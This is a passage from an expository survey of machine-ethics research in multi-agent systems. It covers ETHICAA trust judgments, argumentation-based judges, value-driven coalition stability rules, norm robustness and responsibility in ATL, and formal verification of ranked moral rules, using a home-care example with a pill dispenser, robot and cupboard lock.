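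The run shows that the judge can sort agents by how far their trades fit its own ethics. But the scores of 0 and 1 can be misleading. An agent that trades at random in a single approved company has no ethics, yet it gets a perfect score and the judge would count it as congruent. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their model evaluates only whether conduct conforms, not the intentions behind it. That may be acceptable if the random trader will always stay with the same company, but its score wouldn't justify giving it a wider portfolio.

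The simulation also doesn't account for some of the misconduct that motivated it. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* lists spoofing among the harmful practices that automated trading has brought. A spoofer places orders to mislead other traders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. The agents update their images of one another only when a trade goes through, so a cancelled order would never count against the trader who placed it.

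The experiment by Boissier and colleagues is a proof of concept for the scoring. They report how the scores developed, but not whether agents that relied on them chose better partners or made better investments, so any benefit to cooperation remains untested.

### What the model takes for granted

The 2016 model assumes that all agents share one vocabulary of values and moral valuations. Cointe and colleagues say that later work could allow several, but the 2018 version keeps the assumption. The agents can still define each word differently, because each has its own value supports. In the woman's home, the dispenser might define "privacy" as keeping data from strangers, while the robot defines it as disclosing nothing without consent. They can discover this difference by exchanging value supports. They would have more trouble if the pharmacy used only the term "data security" for the same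 concern. Devices from different makers are likely to differ in this way, so they would first need an agreed standard list.

Informed judgments also depend on knowing another agent's reasons. Cointe and colleagues leave open how agents would learn these, but mention common knowledge, direct communication and inference. Boissier and colleagues answer that agents can't count on communication, so they have to learn about one another's ethics from observed behaviour. This is sensible, especially since an agent could lie about its reasons. Little John could clear himself by claiming that he thought Peter was poor, and Robin Hood couldn't check.

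However, behaviour often fits more than one set of reasons. If Little John watches Friar Tuck, he will see him always keep the band's rule against robbing the poor, but he won't learn that the friar objects to all theft. Boissier and colleagues admit this limit, and also that a judge that finds an action unethical can't tell whether the other agent has different moral rules, different principles or a different view of the situation. These call for different responses. A robot that disagrees with the dispenser about the facts should share its camera data, but that won't help if they disagree about what privacy requires.

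The third assumption is that conduct is visible. In the market, every agent hears of every completed trade. In a home, the robot may never learn whom the messaging service contacted, and giving it access to the outgoing messages would create a new privacy risk. An agent that hasn't observed another's conduct can ask other agents for their opinion, which is the usual way to build a reputation in such systems. Boissier and colleagues also raise the possibility of judging agents by the company they keep. In their example, the Sheriff of Nottingham revises his opinion of Friar Tuck when the friar joins Robin Hood's band, though he hasn't seen the friar do anything new. This would be unfair to the friar if he still follows the same rule as before.

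Omissions are even harder to judge because the record contains only actions, so a messaging service that fails to send an alarm may leave nothing to evaluate. A designer can treat waiting as an action, as the Robin Hood program does, but then someone has to decide when an idle device counts as waiting.

### Judges that weigh arguments

Later researchers have reused the judging part of this work to train learning agents, using the judgments as rewards. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* presents simplified ETHICAA agents that each judge by a single moral value. These agents keep the value supports and moral rules but drop the ethical principles. Their judgments are partially informed, since they receive the same observations as the learner but no information about how it reached its decision.

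Without ranked principles, the judges need another way to settle disagreements. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) converted the verdicts into numbers, but suggested that argumentation would resolve conflicts between judges better. Boissier and colleagues had already considered argumentation in 2017, partly because it would let one agent explain to another why an action was acceptable.

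*AJAR* (2023) put this idea into practice, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes how it works. Each judge still has one moral value, but it also has a network of arguments for and against an action, some of which attack others. The judge selects the arguments that apply in the current situation. Among these, it accepts those that nothing attacks, rejects whatever they attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. It can then score the action, for example by dividing the number of accepted arguments in favour by the total number accepted for and against. The score is ½ if there are none.

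This lets a judge accept an excuse. Suppose Robin Hood has one argument for Little John, that he gave away his own money, and one against, that he gave it to Peter, who is rich. One of the two arguments is in Little John's favour, so the score is 0.5. A further argument, that Little John believed Peter was poor, defeats the objection. Only the argument in his favour is then counted, and the score rises to 1. Robin Hood can now reach a fairer verdict without replacing all his beliefs with Little John's, and anyone who examines the network can see which argument changed the score. The person who writes the arguments still has to decide whether a mistaken belief is a good excuse.

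*Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) describes a project, funded for 2026 and 2027, that is studying how argumentation can both build such judgments and explain them, including to designers who are not AI experts.

Alcaraz also builds on Jiminy, an architecture in which a separate program represents each party with an interest in a device, such as the family, the manufacturer and the law. The programs put forward arguments about what the device may do. Alcaraz sees a major advantage in this approach because the parties can resolve conflicts through argument and don't need a single, consistent ethical model. If the parties only voted, one of them might have a decisive argument that the others never heard.

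The drawback is that each party must reveal its reasons. Alcaraz notes that a manufacturer may not want to disclose how its product works or what agreements it has made with other firms. The pharmacy and the robot's maker could well object on the same grounds, and their devices would then again have to judge each other without knowing the reasons behind each other's conduct.

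## Forming coalitions among agents with different values

An agent can use trust to judge which partners are acceptable, but trust doesn't settle who works with whom when agents want different groups. Game theorists study this problem with hedonic games, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. Each agent ranks all the coalitions it could belong to, including the one that contains only itself. A solution is a partition of all the agents into separate coalitions that no agent will leave under a stated rule. The number of possible partitions rises from five with three agents to 877 with seven.

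Boissier and colleagues argue in their 2018 report for ETHICAA that this rule expresses an ethical stance, since it determines how much an agent considers others before leaving them.

### Three rules for leaving

Suppose the three devices in the woman's home have these preferences:

- The messaging service most wants all three devices to work together. Failing that, it prefers to work alone.
- The dispenser and the robot most want to work as a pair, because the service leaks private notices. Their second choice is the group of three, and their third is to work alone.
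- Any other pair is worse for both its members than working alone.

A partition of agents into coalitions is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another existing coalition or be alone. Agents can move without anyone's permission under this definition. Under individual stability, an agent can join a coalition only if no current member would be worse off. A partition is in the core if no set of agents would all prefer to leave and form a new coalition together.

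| Rule | All three together | Dispenser and robot as a pair, service alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | Stable | Unstable: the service joins the pair |
| Individual stability | Stable | Stable: the pair keeps the service out |
| Core | Unstable: the dispenser and robot leave together | Stable |

The other three partitions fail under every rule. So the same preferences lead to different groups depending on whether agents can push their way in, refuse a newcomer or walk out together. (Boissier and colleagues use a game with these preferences in one of their proofs, though without the devices.)

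*Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) describes the rules for moving between coalitions in terms of consent. Individual stability requires the consent of the agents that the mover joins, and "contractual" rules require the consent of those it leaves. Contractual individual stability requires both. According to *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026), it is the only one of the four single-agent rules that guarantees a stable partition in every game. However, *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (2019) points out that a partition can satisfy this rule even if some agent would rather be alone, because its partners can refuse to let it leave.

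Boissier and colleagues read Nash stability as a kind of individualism and contractual individual stability as a kind of politeness. But a standard hedonic game applies the same stability rule to every agent, so they must all be individualistic or all be polite.

### When each agent has its own rule

In *Jeux de coalitions hédoniques à concepts de solution multiples*, Vallée and Bonnet (2018) let each agent choose its own rule for accepting a partition of the agents into coalitions. They compare this to online gaming, where some players quit a match they dislike and others stay because they respect their partners. A partition is "consensually stable" if every agent accepts it under its own rule.

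A stable partition of agents into coalitions may not exist. In one game with two agents, the first wants to be alone, while the second wants company and can join the first without its permission. The first agent leaves whenever they are together, and the second then follows it.

A consensually stable partition can also be a poor one. In another game, agents 1 and 2 work together and agent 3 works alone, although all three would prefer to form a single group. Agent 3 could form that group by joining the others, but its rule requires only that it be no worse off than it would be alone. Agent 1 considers only moves it can make by itself, and none of those helps it. Agent 2 is in the coalition it likes least, but it is polite, so it won't leave if that would make agent 1 worse off, as it would here.

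Boissier and colleagues tested how often agreement is possible by generating 1,000 games for each group size from three to seven, with random preferences and random rules. About 80% of the games with three agents had a consensually stable partition, compared with only around 40% of those with seven. Yet the average number of such partitions per game rose from 1.2 to 6.1, because the seven-agent games that had any averaged about fifteen. Of the stable partitions with seven agents, 86% were Pareto-optimal.

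In the same report, agents can also rank the rules, so that an agent can fall back on its second choice if its first fails. The best partition is then the one in which the largest concession by any agent is smallest. If partitions tie, the next-largest concessions are compared, and so on. This criterion is called leximax stability.

In one example, agent 1 wants to pair with agent 2, while agents 2 and 3 want to pair with each other. All three have the same first-choice rule, which accepts only their favourite coalition. If agents 2 and 3 pair up, agent 1 falls back on its second rule and the others concede nothing. If agents 1 and 2 pair up, agent 3 falls back on its second rule and agent 2 on its fifth. Leximax stability selects the partition that pairs agents 2 and 3, because a drop to second place is smaller than a drop to fifth.

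Concessions were small in simulations. Among 10,000 random games with five agents, about 60% needed no concession, and another 31% needed one agent to drop one place on its list of rules. In 98% of the games, at most two agents had to drop one place each. A solution always exists if every agent's list includes a rule that can always be satisfied, such as being no worse off than it would be alone.

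These figures come from random preferences, and real agents' preferences are likely to agree or clash in more regular ways. The method also treats one step down the list as the same sacrifice for every agent. That seems wrong if the rules stand for values, since one agent may barely distinguish its first two rules while another regards its second as a betrayal. An agent can protect itself by listing only the rules it could live with, but then the group may find no solution.

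These rules can also be hard to compute. If a program has every agent's full ranking, it can quickly check whether one agent accepts a given partition under most of them. The exception is Pareto optimality, for which the check is coNP-complete, so the work can grow exponentially with every known method. Boissier and colleagues show that deciding whether a consensually stable partition exists is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Roughly speaking, even if a program guessed the right partition, confirming it could still be hard. The rankings also become unmanageable as agents are added, because each of *n* agents must rank 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, which is 64 for seven agents and more than half a million for twenty.

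### Liberty, altruism and hedonism

Standard rules all assume that an agent moves only if it gains. Boissier and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call deviation games, where a designer builds each agent's rule from simple conditions. *Modélisation de valeurs humaines* (Vallée, Bonnet and de Swarte, 2018) presents the same model and uses it to define three values.

Let C(*i*) be agent *i*'s present coalition and M the new coalition it would help to form. The main conditions, with letters chosen here for simplicity, are:

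- R, the mover gains: M ≻ᵢ C(*i*), which means that *i* prefers M to its present coalition.
- A, the agents it joins gain: M ≻ⱼ C(*j*) for every other member *j* of M.
- L, the agents left behind gain: C(*k*) \ M ≻ₖ C(*k*) for every agent *k* that loses a partner, where C(*k*) \ M is what remains of its coalition.

The weaker versions A⁻ and L⁻ only require those agents to be no worse off. Nash stability corresponds to R for an agent that moves by itself, and the core corresponds to R and A together.

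| Value | The agent moves if | Stable partitions of the three devices |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A⁻ and L⁻ | Pair, with the service alone |
| Altruism | It moves by itself, at least one other agent gains and no other agent loses | Pair, with the service alone |
| Hedonism | R, A and L | Both the pair and the group of three |

The definition of liberty follows Mill and the French Declaration of 1789, which allow people to do whatever doesn't harm others. For altruism, the researchers draw on Comte's "living for others" and on Ayn Rand, who fiercely opposed it. Their hedonism comes from Chamfort's maxim about enjoying life and helping others to enjoy it without harming anyone, so it involves much more concern for others than the everyday meaning of the word. They use Durkheim's term "altruistic suicide" for an altruistic move that doesn't benefit the mover. In the home, the service would make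 such a move by leaving the group of three so that the other two could work as a pair.

Vallée and colleagues explain that an altruist would never settle without the requirement that no other agent loses. It could move to help one agent at a second agent's expense, and then have an equally good reason to move back. The requirement may still seem strict for an altruist, since people often help one person at some cost to another.

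Agents with different values can take part in the same game. In the main example, four people share two cars. Alice follows liberty, Bob hedonism, Charles selfishness and David altruism. Alice and Charles take one car, and Bob and David take the other. Bob would rather ride with Alice and Charles, and would join them if he were selfish. He stays where he is because Charles wants Alice's company to himself and David would be left alone. Charles already has his favourite arrangement, and neither Alice nor David can move without making someone worse off, so the partition is stable.

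Stable partitions don't always exist for liberty or altruism. Suppose agent A wants company and agent B wants to be alone. If they are apart, B can join A for A's sake. Once they are together, A can leave for B's sake, and the cycle can repeat forever. Vallée and colleagues compare this to two polite people who each insist that the other go first.

A hedonically stable partition always exists because every hedonistic move makes all the agents it affects better off, so the moves can't cycle and must eventually stop. Nash-stable partitions are not always hedonically stable under the two publications' own definitions, although both publications claim they are. Suppose three agents each prefer working as a group of three to being alone, and being alone to being in a pair. If they are all alone, none wants to join just one other, so the partition is Nash-stable. It is not hedonically stable, because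 three hedonists would form the group at once.

The difficulty of finding stable partitions in deviation games remains an open question. Vallée and colleagues leave it to later work, along with the design of a protocol that agents could use to reach such a partition.

### Whether a rule about leaving captures a virtue

Virtues usually involve motives, but Vallée and colleagues leave motives out of their model because the game is static, so an agent has no future in which kindness might be repaid. This is reasonable for a first model, but it means "altruism" describes a pattern of moves. A program that left a group to help its former partners would count as altruistic even if its designer only wanted to save electricity.

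The definition of liberty has a more serious problem. People usually consider a group free if its members could leave without hurting anyone but choose to stay. In this model, an agent that values liberty makes any move that harms nobody, whether or not it wants to. A partition is therefore stable only when no agent has a harmless move left, which nearly means that nobody is free to leave. Letting the agent move only if it also gains is an obvious correction, but it turns the rule into R, A⁻ and L⁻, which the researchers already call weak hedonism.

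Considerate rules can also block changes that would eventually benefit everyone. Boissier and colleagues describe four agents in two pairs, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, who would all be happier as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. If agents 1 and 2 leave to form their pair, agents 3 and 4 are alone and worse off until they pair up too. Liberty, altruism and hedonism all forbid that first step. Agents that follow the core rule would take it, and everyone would end up better off. Their report includes a condition that looks ahead to later moves, but it is not part of any of the three values.

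I would expect a virtue to affect what an agent does inside a coalition as well, and these rules cover only joining and leaving.

### Altruism in the ranking

Another group of researchers puts altruism into the agents' rankings and keeps the standard stability rules. Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, describe games in which each agent divides the others into friends and enemies. An agent's own value for a coalition C is

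val(C) = *n* × (friends in C) − (enemies in C),

where *n* is the number of agents in the game. One more friend therefore always outweighs any number of enemies.

The agent then considers either the average or the minimum of its friends' values. There are three degrees of altruism. A selfish-first agent considers its friends only to break ties, an equal-treatment agent counts itself as one of the group, and an altruistic-treatment agent considers its friends first and itself only to break ties. This lets an agent care more about some agents than others, which Vallée and colleagues' altruists can't do.

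Using the minimum can also have a cruel result, because an agent can raise its score by abandoning its unhappiest friend. In Rothe and Schlotter's example there are five agents, *a* to *e*, and *e*'s only friend is *d*. A selfish-first *d* opposes leaving *e* out, because its own value would fall from 14 to 9. If all five instead give equal treatment and use the minimum, *d*'s score in the full group is only 2, which is *e*'s value with one friend and three enemies (5 − 3). Without *e*, the lowest value among *d* and its remaining friends is 9. The other four all prefer to leave, and *e* is left alone with a value of 0.

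This happens because *d* counts only the friends in its own coalition. *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2023) calls excluding other friends a major disadvantage and proposes a model in which agents count all their friends, including those in other coalitions. If *d* did so, its score after the split would be 0, and it would keep the group together.

Stability is hard to check here as well. Rothe and Schlotter prove that testing whether a partition is in the core is coNP-complete for the equal-treatment and altruistic-treatment versions, and earlier work had shown the same for selfish-first agents. The lists of friends are short, but a program may have to search a vast number of possible breakaway groups. *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* (2017) reported that selfish-first games always have a partition in the core, and listed as open whether the same holds for the other two degrees of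 altruism.

### People outside the coalition

None of these models protects people who aren't players. In the woman's home, only the messaging service can call for help. If the dispenser and the robot work as a pair without it, nobody receives an alarm when she falls. Yet that partition is stable under individual stability, the core, liberty, altruism and hedonism. Only Nash stability rules it out, and only because the service can join the pair for its own benefit without their consent.

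Stability rules give little protection to agents in other coalitions. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) defines a broad class of these rules, under which a move's validity depends only on how it affects the agent that moves and the coalitions that agent leaves and joins. The altruism condition of Vallée and colleagues mentions every other agent, but this adds little protection because a hedonic game assumes that agents care only about their own coalition. If two trading programs form a coalition and drive a third out of the market, the third counts as unaffected as long as its own partners stay the same. Likewise, a band of robbers could be stable under any of these rules whether it robbed the rich or the poor.

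A designer could protect the woman by writing her interests into the devices' preferences. If the dispenser and the robot ranked the group of three first because she needs the alarm, all six rules would select only that group, so the choice between selfishness, liberty and altruism would not affect the result. Her protection would depend on whether the pharmacy and the robot's maker had ranked her safety above their objections to the service.

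## How many agents must obey for a rule to hold

A family can rarely change how a manufacturer's device ranks its partners, but it can give the devices norms. The norms protect the woman only if the devices follow them, so the family needs to know what happens when one device doesn't.

In *Robust Normative Systems* (2008), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out that an agent may break a norm by accident, for gain, or for no good reason, as a computer virus might. A designer can try to make obedience pay, but this isn't always possible and won't stop a virus. Penalties require someone to detect the violation and reach the violator. Ågotnes and his colleagues therefore ask how much disobedience a set of norms can tolerate.

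### Norms as forbidden moves

Suppose the woman's evening tablets are in a cupboard with an electronic lock. The dispenser and the robot can each take out a dose and hand it to her. They take turns all evening, and the lock acts after each turn. The lock can close the cupboard once a dose is out. The family wants to prevent a double dose.

A logician would draw this system as a graph of states and moves. Each state records how many doses she has had (none, one, or more than one), whether the cupboard is open, and which of the cycle's four turns comes next. There are at most 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 states. Each arrow between states is a move by the device whose turn it is.

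A social law, also called a normative system, is a set of forbidden arrows. The family's law forbids the dispenser and the robot from handing over a dose if she has already had one, and forbids the lock from leaving the cupboard open after a dose. A law must leave a legal move in every state, or obedient agents would get stuck. Here the dispenser and the robot can always wait, and the lock can close the cupboard or keep it closed.

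Early work on social laws assumed that every agent obeys, so a program could test a law by deleting all the forbidden moves from the model. Ågotnes and colleagues delete only the forbidden moves of obedient agents. A disobedient agent keeps both its legal and its illegal moves, since it may still follow the law sometimes.

In their notation, K is the graph, η the law, C the coalition that obeys, and η↾C the forbidden moves that belong to C. The law works for an objective φ if

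K † (η↾C) ⊨ φ,

which means that φ is true in the graph that remains after the deletion. The results for the cupboard are:

| Devices that obey | Can she get a double dose? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Dispenser only | Yes: it gives the first dose, the lock stays open and the robot gives another |
| Robot only | Yes: the lock stays open and the dispenser gives doses on two of its turns |
| Lock only | No: the cupboard closes after the first dose |
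| Dispenser and robot | No: neither gives a second dose |
| Lock and one or both of the others | No |

### What a coalition can ensure

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic for statements of the form "coalition C can ensure p". The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□p means that the members of C have a strategy that keeps p true forever, whatever the other agents do. A strategy specifies a move for every situation. Other formulas replace □ ("always") with "in the next state" or "until".

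For the cupboard, ⟨⟨lock⟩⟩□¬double is true, and ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩□¬double is false because the robot can't stop the dispenser. In older temporal logics, a designer could state only that something happens on every path through the graph or on at least one. The designer could therefore state that the three devices might avoid a double dose, which is much weaker than stating that the lock can prevent one.

A program checks ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□p by elimination. It starts with all the states where p holds, removes any state from which C can't force the next state to be among those left, and repeats this until nothing changes. The formula is true in the states that remain.

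To test the robot, the program first removes the state in which one dose is out, the cupboard is open and it is the dispenser's turn, because the dispenser can hand over another dose. It then removes the state just before that, on the lock's turn, because the lock may leave the cupboard open. The removals continue back to the start of the evening, so the robot can't guarantee that the rule holds. When the program tests the lock instead, the removals stop at the lock's turn, because the lock can close the cupboard. Alur and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph and the length of the formula.

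### Testing a law and finding one

*Social Laws in Alternating Time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) applies ATL to social laws. A law is effective if its objective holds when all agents obey. An objective is feasible if some law is effective for it, and synthesis means constructing such a law. A program can test a given law quickly by deleting the forbidden moves and checking the formula, but deciding feasibility is NP-complete. The number of candidate laws doubles with each move that a law could forbid, so thirty such moves allow about a billion laws.

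The objective also has to include everything that matters. A law that made the dispenser and the robot wait forever would prevent a double dose, but the woman would never get her tablets. The family could add the objective that she gets a dose, and forbid both devices from waiting on any turn before she has had one.

### How many violators a law can tolerate

Ågotnes and colleagues call a coalition sufficient if the law works whenever all its members obey, whatever the other agents do. The lock alone is sufficient to prevent a double dose, and so are the dispenser and the robot together. A coalition is necessary if the law works only when all its members obey. No device is necessary here, because each of those two coalitions is sufficient without the other.

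The resilience of a law is the largest number of violators it can tolerate, whichever agents they are. The cupboard law has a resilience of 1. It still holds with two violators if they are the dispenser and the robot, but it fails if one of the two is the lock.

A law is *k*-robust if it works exactly when at least *k* agents obey. The double-dose law isn't *k*-robust for any *k*, because two obedient devices are always enough but one is enough only if it is the lock. If the family also requires that she gets a dose, the lock alone is no longer enough, since the other two devices might hand over nothing. Any two obedient devices can guarantee exactly one dose and no single device can, so the extended law is 2-robust.

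Designers often can't express the condition as a number and need a logical formula about which agents obey. For the original law, the formula is "the lock, or both the dispenser and the robot". Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that won't overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works.

Resilience also depends on how scarce resources are. In the paper's main example, four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and the law requires any agent that holds everything it needs to release it all. Two agents need the printer, and either could keep it forever, so both must obey and the resilience is 0. If one of them leaves, the law holds as long as any two of the remaining three obey, and the resilience rises to 1.

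More obedience can sometimes defeat an objective. Suppose the woman drops her first tablet down the sink, and the family wants a replacement to remain possible. That objective holds if all three devices disobey, but fails as soon as the lock obeys. This is why a sufficient coalition must work with every possible set of additional obedient agents, and why sufficiency can be hard to check:

| Question | Complexity |
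|---|---|
| Does this law work if everyone obeys? | Polynomial time |
| Does any law work if everyone obeys? | NP-complete |
| Is this coalition sufficient? | co-NP-complete |
| Is this coalition necessary? | co-NP-complete |
| Do any *k* obedient agents suffice? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a law for which this reliable coalition is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Sufficiency is much easier to check for objectives that must hold on every path, including many safety rules such as "never a double dose". Having more agents obey only removes paths, so it can't break such an objective, and one test with only the coalition obeying is enough.

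The last question in the table is useful to a family that trusts only some of its devices. If the family trusts only the lock, a suitable law exists. If it trusts only the robot, no law can prevent a double dose, because the dispenser could still give her two doses.

### The price of a spare safeguard

The cupboard law tolerates a violator because it forbids more than it needs to. A law that restrained only the lock would also be effective, but it would fail whenever the lock failed. Ågotnes and colleagues expect this trade-off in general, and observe that if a law forbids no more than it needs to, every agent it restrains must obey for the law to work.

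Methods that look for the cheapest law are therefore likely to remove the spare safeguard. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, assume that each agent bears a fixed cost for every move the law forbids it, and that the designer compensates it. The designer assigns values to ATL formulas and adds up the values of those that hold under the law. If costs were known, the best law would maximise

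value − Σᵢ (agent *i*'s cost per forbidden move × number of its forbidden moves).

Suppose the family values "never a double dose" at 100. Each prohibition subtracts 3 from that value if it applies to the lock and 4 if it applies to either other device. The lock needs two prohibitions, one after each of the other devices' turns, which subtract 6. The dispenser and the robot need one each, which together subtract 8. Restraining only the lock therefore leaves 94, restraining the other two leaves 92, and restraining all three leaves 86, so the lock-only law is best. Its value is calculated on the assumption that the lock obeys. The cupboard is then never open after a dose, so further prohibitions for that situation would only lower the total.

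In practice each agent knows its own cost and may overstate it. Wu and colleagues design an auction whose payments ensure that agents do best by reporting honestly and don't lose by taking part. Choosing the law is FPᴺᴾ-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem, but they translate it into integer linear programming, for which mature solvers exist. They support the method with proofs and worked examples.

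The designer must still know how likely each possible cost is, which may be realistic for a large market but seems unlikely for a family. The fixed cost is also crude, because forbidding the robot to give a second dose would cost the same as forbidding it to call a nurse. Wu and colleagues defend the fixed cost by arguing that agents often can't work out a separate cost for each restriction, and they leave more general costs to later work.

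### Who could have prevented a double dose

Suppose the dispenser hands over a dose, the lock stays open, and the robot hands over another. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of ATL to determine which groups are responsible for such an outcome. A group has backward responsibility for an outcome that has occurred if, at some earlier point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, given what its members knew, and no smaller group within it had such a strategy. The smallest groups that can still prevent an outcome have forward responsibility for it, which a designer can use to assign tasks.

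The groups responsible for the double dose are the lock by itself, and the dispenser and robot together. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among the devices using the Shapley value, a standard way to share a result according to each member's contribution. The three devices are added to a group one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In each order, one device turns a group that couldn't have prevented the double dose into one that could. The lock does so in four orders, and the dispenser and robot in one each, so the lock's share is 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each.

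These shares measure power, not fault. The dispenser gave a permitted first dose, yet it gets the same share as the robot, which gave the forbidden second dose. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using the shares to divide a sanction, but they leave the agents' obligations to future work. Until someone adds them, a family that divided a fine this way would penalize the dispenser even though it broke no norm.

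The result also differs from that of a causal analysis. In one of their examples, an enemy poisons a traveller's water, a second enemy unknowingly empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Neither enemy alone could have guaranteed his survival, so each gets half the responsibility. Under a causal definition by Chockler and Halpern, the second enemy gets all of it, because the traveller died from lack of water. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use one definition of responsibility for what players could knowingly have prevented and another for what they caused, perhaps unknowingly.

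Sometimes no single agent could have prevented an outcome. If the cupboard had no lock, only the dispenser and the robot together could rule out a double dose, so neither would be individually responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that when agents have perfect information, a decision procedure avoids all such gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", roughly one that always ends up giving a single agent the power to decide. Adding a lock that can always prevent a double dose closes this gap, but a designer may not want one device to have that much power over every decision in the home. Care homes also need to settle the separate question of which person or firm is responsible for a device.

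### When the model is wrong

These results depend on the graph. In the example the devices take turns, but in a real home the dispenser and the robot might reach for the cupboard at the same moment. Neither has detected a first dose, so the rule allows each to hand one over, and the woman gets two even though every device obeys. The family could forbid one of them to give the first dose, or use a logic that restricts joint actions, such as Co-ATL, which Wu and colleagues mention.

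The number of turns matters too. If the dispenser, the lock and the robot each had only one turn, in that order, any one of them could have prevented the double dose, and each would get a third of the responsibility. A graph may also omit someone, such as a daughter who brings tablets in her handbag. It is also correct only if an obedient lock actually closes the cupboard, which requires a separate proof about the lock's program.

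Devices also may not know what the others have done. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the dispenser has already given a dose. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require an agent's strategy to choose the same move in any two states the agent can't tell apart, so the robot can't follow the norm "hand over a dose only if she hasn't had one". It must either hand over a dose in both cases or wait in both. The dispenser could report each dose to the robot, or the family could base the robot's norm on something it can observe, such as a light on the cupboard.

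Checking is much harder when agents see only part of the state. Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL formulas is then undecidable in general, so no program can always give the answer. Yazdanpanah and colleagues avoid this by considering only strategies that depend solely on what an agent currently observes. Checking whether a group is responsible is then Δ₂ᵖ-complete, so a program could do it in polynomial time if it had a fast solver for NP problems. In *STV*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019) present an experimental tool for checking strategies under imperfect information and describe the problem as hard both in theory and in practice.

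The size of the model is a problem even when every device sees everything, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. If the cupboard model also recorded twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the nurse is in the house or the robot is charging, its 24 states could become about 25 million. Even a check that takes time proportional to the size of the graph would be slow for a whole hospital ward.

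"Can ensure" is also an all-or-nothing standard. If the lock jams one night in a thousand and the graph includes that possibility, the lock can't ensure the woman's safety, although it makes her much safer. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) add probabilities to a logic of time, knowledge and strategic power, so that a group can be responsible for taking a risk. They report an efficient procedure for checking the logic's formulas.

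A robot that replaces a tablet lost down the sink breaks the norm, but it may have a good reason. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should monitor behaviour and assess what kind of disobedience has occurred before choosing a response. The system can sanction a violation and also log it as a sign that the norm needs reform, while "trolls" are sanctioned but have no influence on reform. Someone would still have to decide whether the robot in the woman's home had a good reason, because a camera image of an empty sink would not show that.

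## Proving in advance that an agent follows an ethical rule

The results for the medicine cupboard assume that an obedient lock closes the cupboard once a dose is out. A technician could test the lock a thousand times and still miss a sequence of requests that leaves the cupboard open. A formal proof covers every sequence that the description of the lock allows.

It is harder to prove that an agent follows moral rules than that it follows safety rules, because an agent whose moral rules conflict has to break one of them. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon note in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (2017) that verification tools check whether a property is always true. They therefore translate the moral rules and their order of priority into new properties that the agent can always satisfy, a method from Mermet and Simon's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in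 Multiagent Systems* (2016). Both papers are part of the ETHICAA project.

### Turning two conflicting rules into properties

Mermet and Simon write a moral rule as a condition and the values a variable may take when that condition holds. For a self-driving car, a rule of caution limits the speed to 30 km/h on ice, and a rule of respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. The car can't follow both rules on an icy motorway. An ethical rule, in their sense, ranks the moral rules for a given situation. It might always put caution first, or it might put respect for other drivers first when the car is on its way to an emergency department.

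Suppose the first moral rule applies when *w*₁ is true and restricts a variable V to the set S₁, and the second does the same with *w*₂ and S₂. If the first rule has priority whenever *c* is true, the translation produces three properties:

| Property | Meaning | For the car, with caution first |
|---|---|---|
| *c* → (*w*₁ → V ∈ S₁) | The agent keeps the first rule whenever it applies | On ice, at most 30 km/h |
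| *c* → (¬*w*₁ → (*w*₂ → V ∈ S₂)) | The agent keeps the second rule when the first doesn't apply | On a motorway without ice, at least 80 km/h |
| (*c* ∧ *w*₁ ∧ *w*₂) → (S₁ ∩ S₂ ≠ ∅ → V ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂) | When both apply, the agent keeps both if it can | No effect, since no speed satisfies both rules |

These properties don't conflict, so one program can have all three. If the order of the rules is different in an emergency, the translation adds a second set of properties with the two rules swapped. The car must then drive at 80 km/h or more on ice, which a prover would accept even though few passengers would want it.

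The 2017 article attaches each moral rule to a value, such as prudence or respect, and ranks the values. A designer can then add another rule about prudence without ranking it separately. Bonnet and colleagues assume that two rules with the same value never conflict, and admit that someone still has to check this.

### From goals to proof obligations

To prove that an agent has these properties, Mermet and Simon use GDT4MAS, a framework they developed earlier. A designer describes the agent as a goal decomposition tree, with its main goal at the root. Each goal has a plan, which is either a single action or a set of subgoals. In one example, an agent has to light a room. It first tries to enter, because a photoelectric cell should detect it and switch on the lamp. The cell doesn't always work, so the agent may have to use the switch.

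Every goal has a satisfaction condition, which is true if the goal succeeds. A goal that can fail also has a property that is guaranteed to hold if it fails. For example, when an agent succeeds in opening a door, the door is open and the agent hasn't moved. When it fails, the door isn't open, but the agent still hasn't moved.

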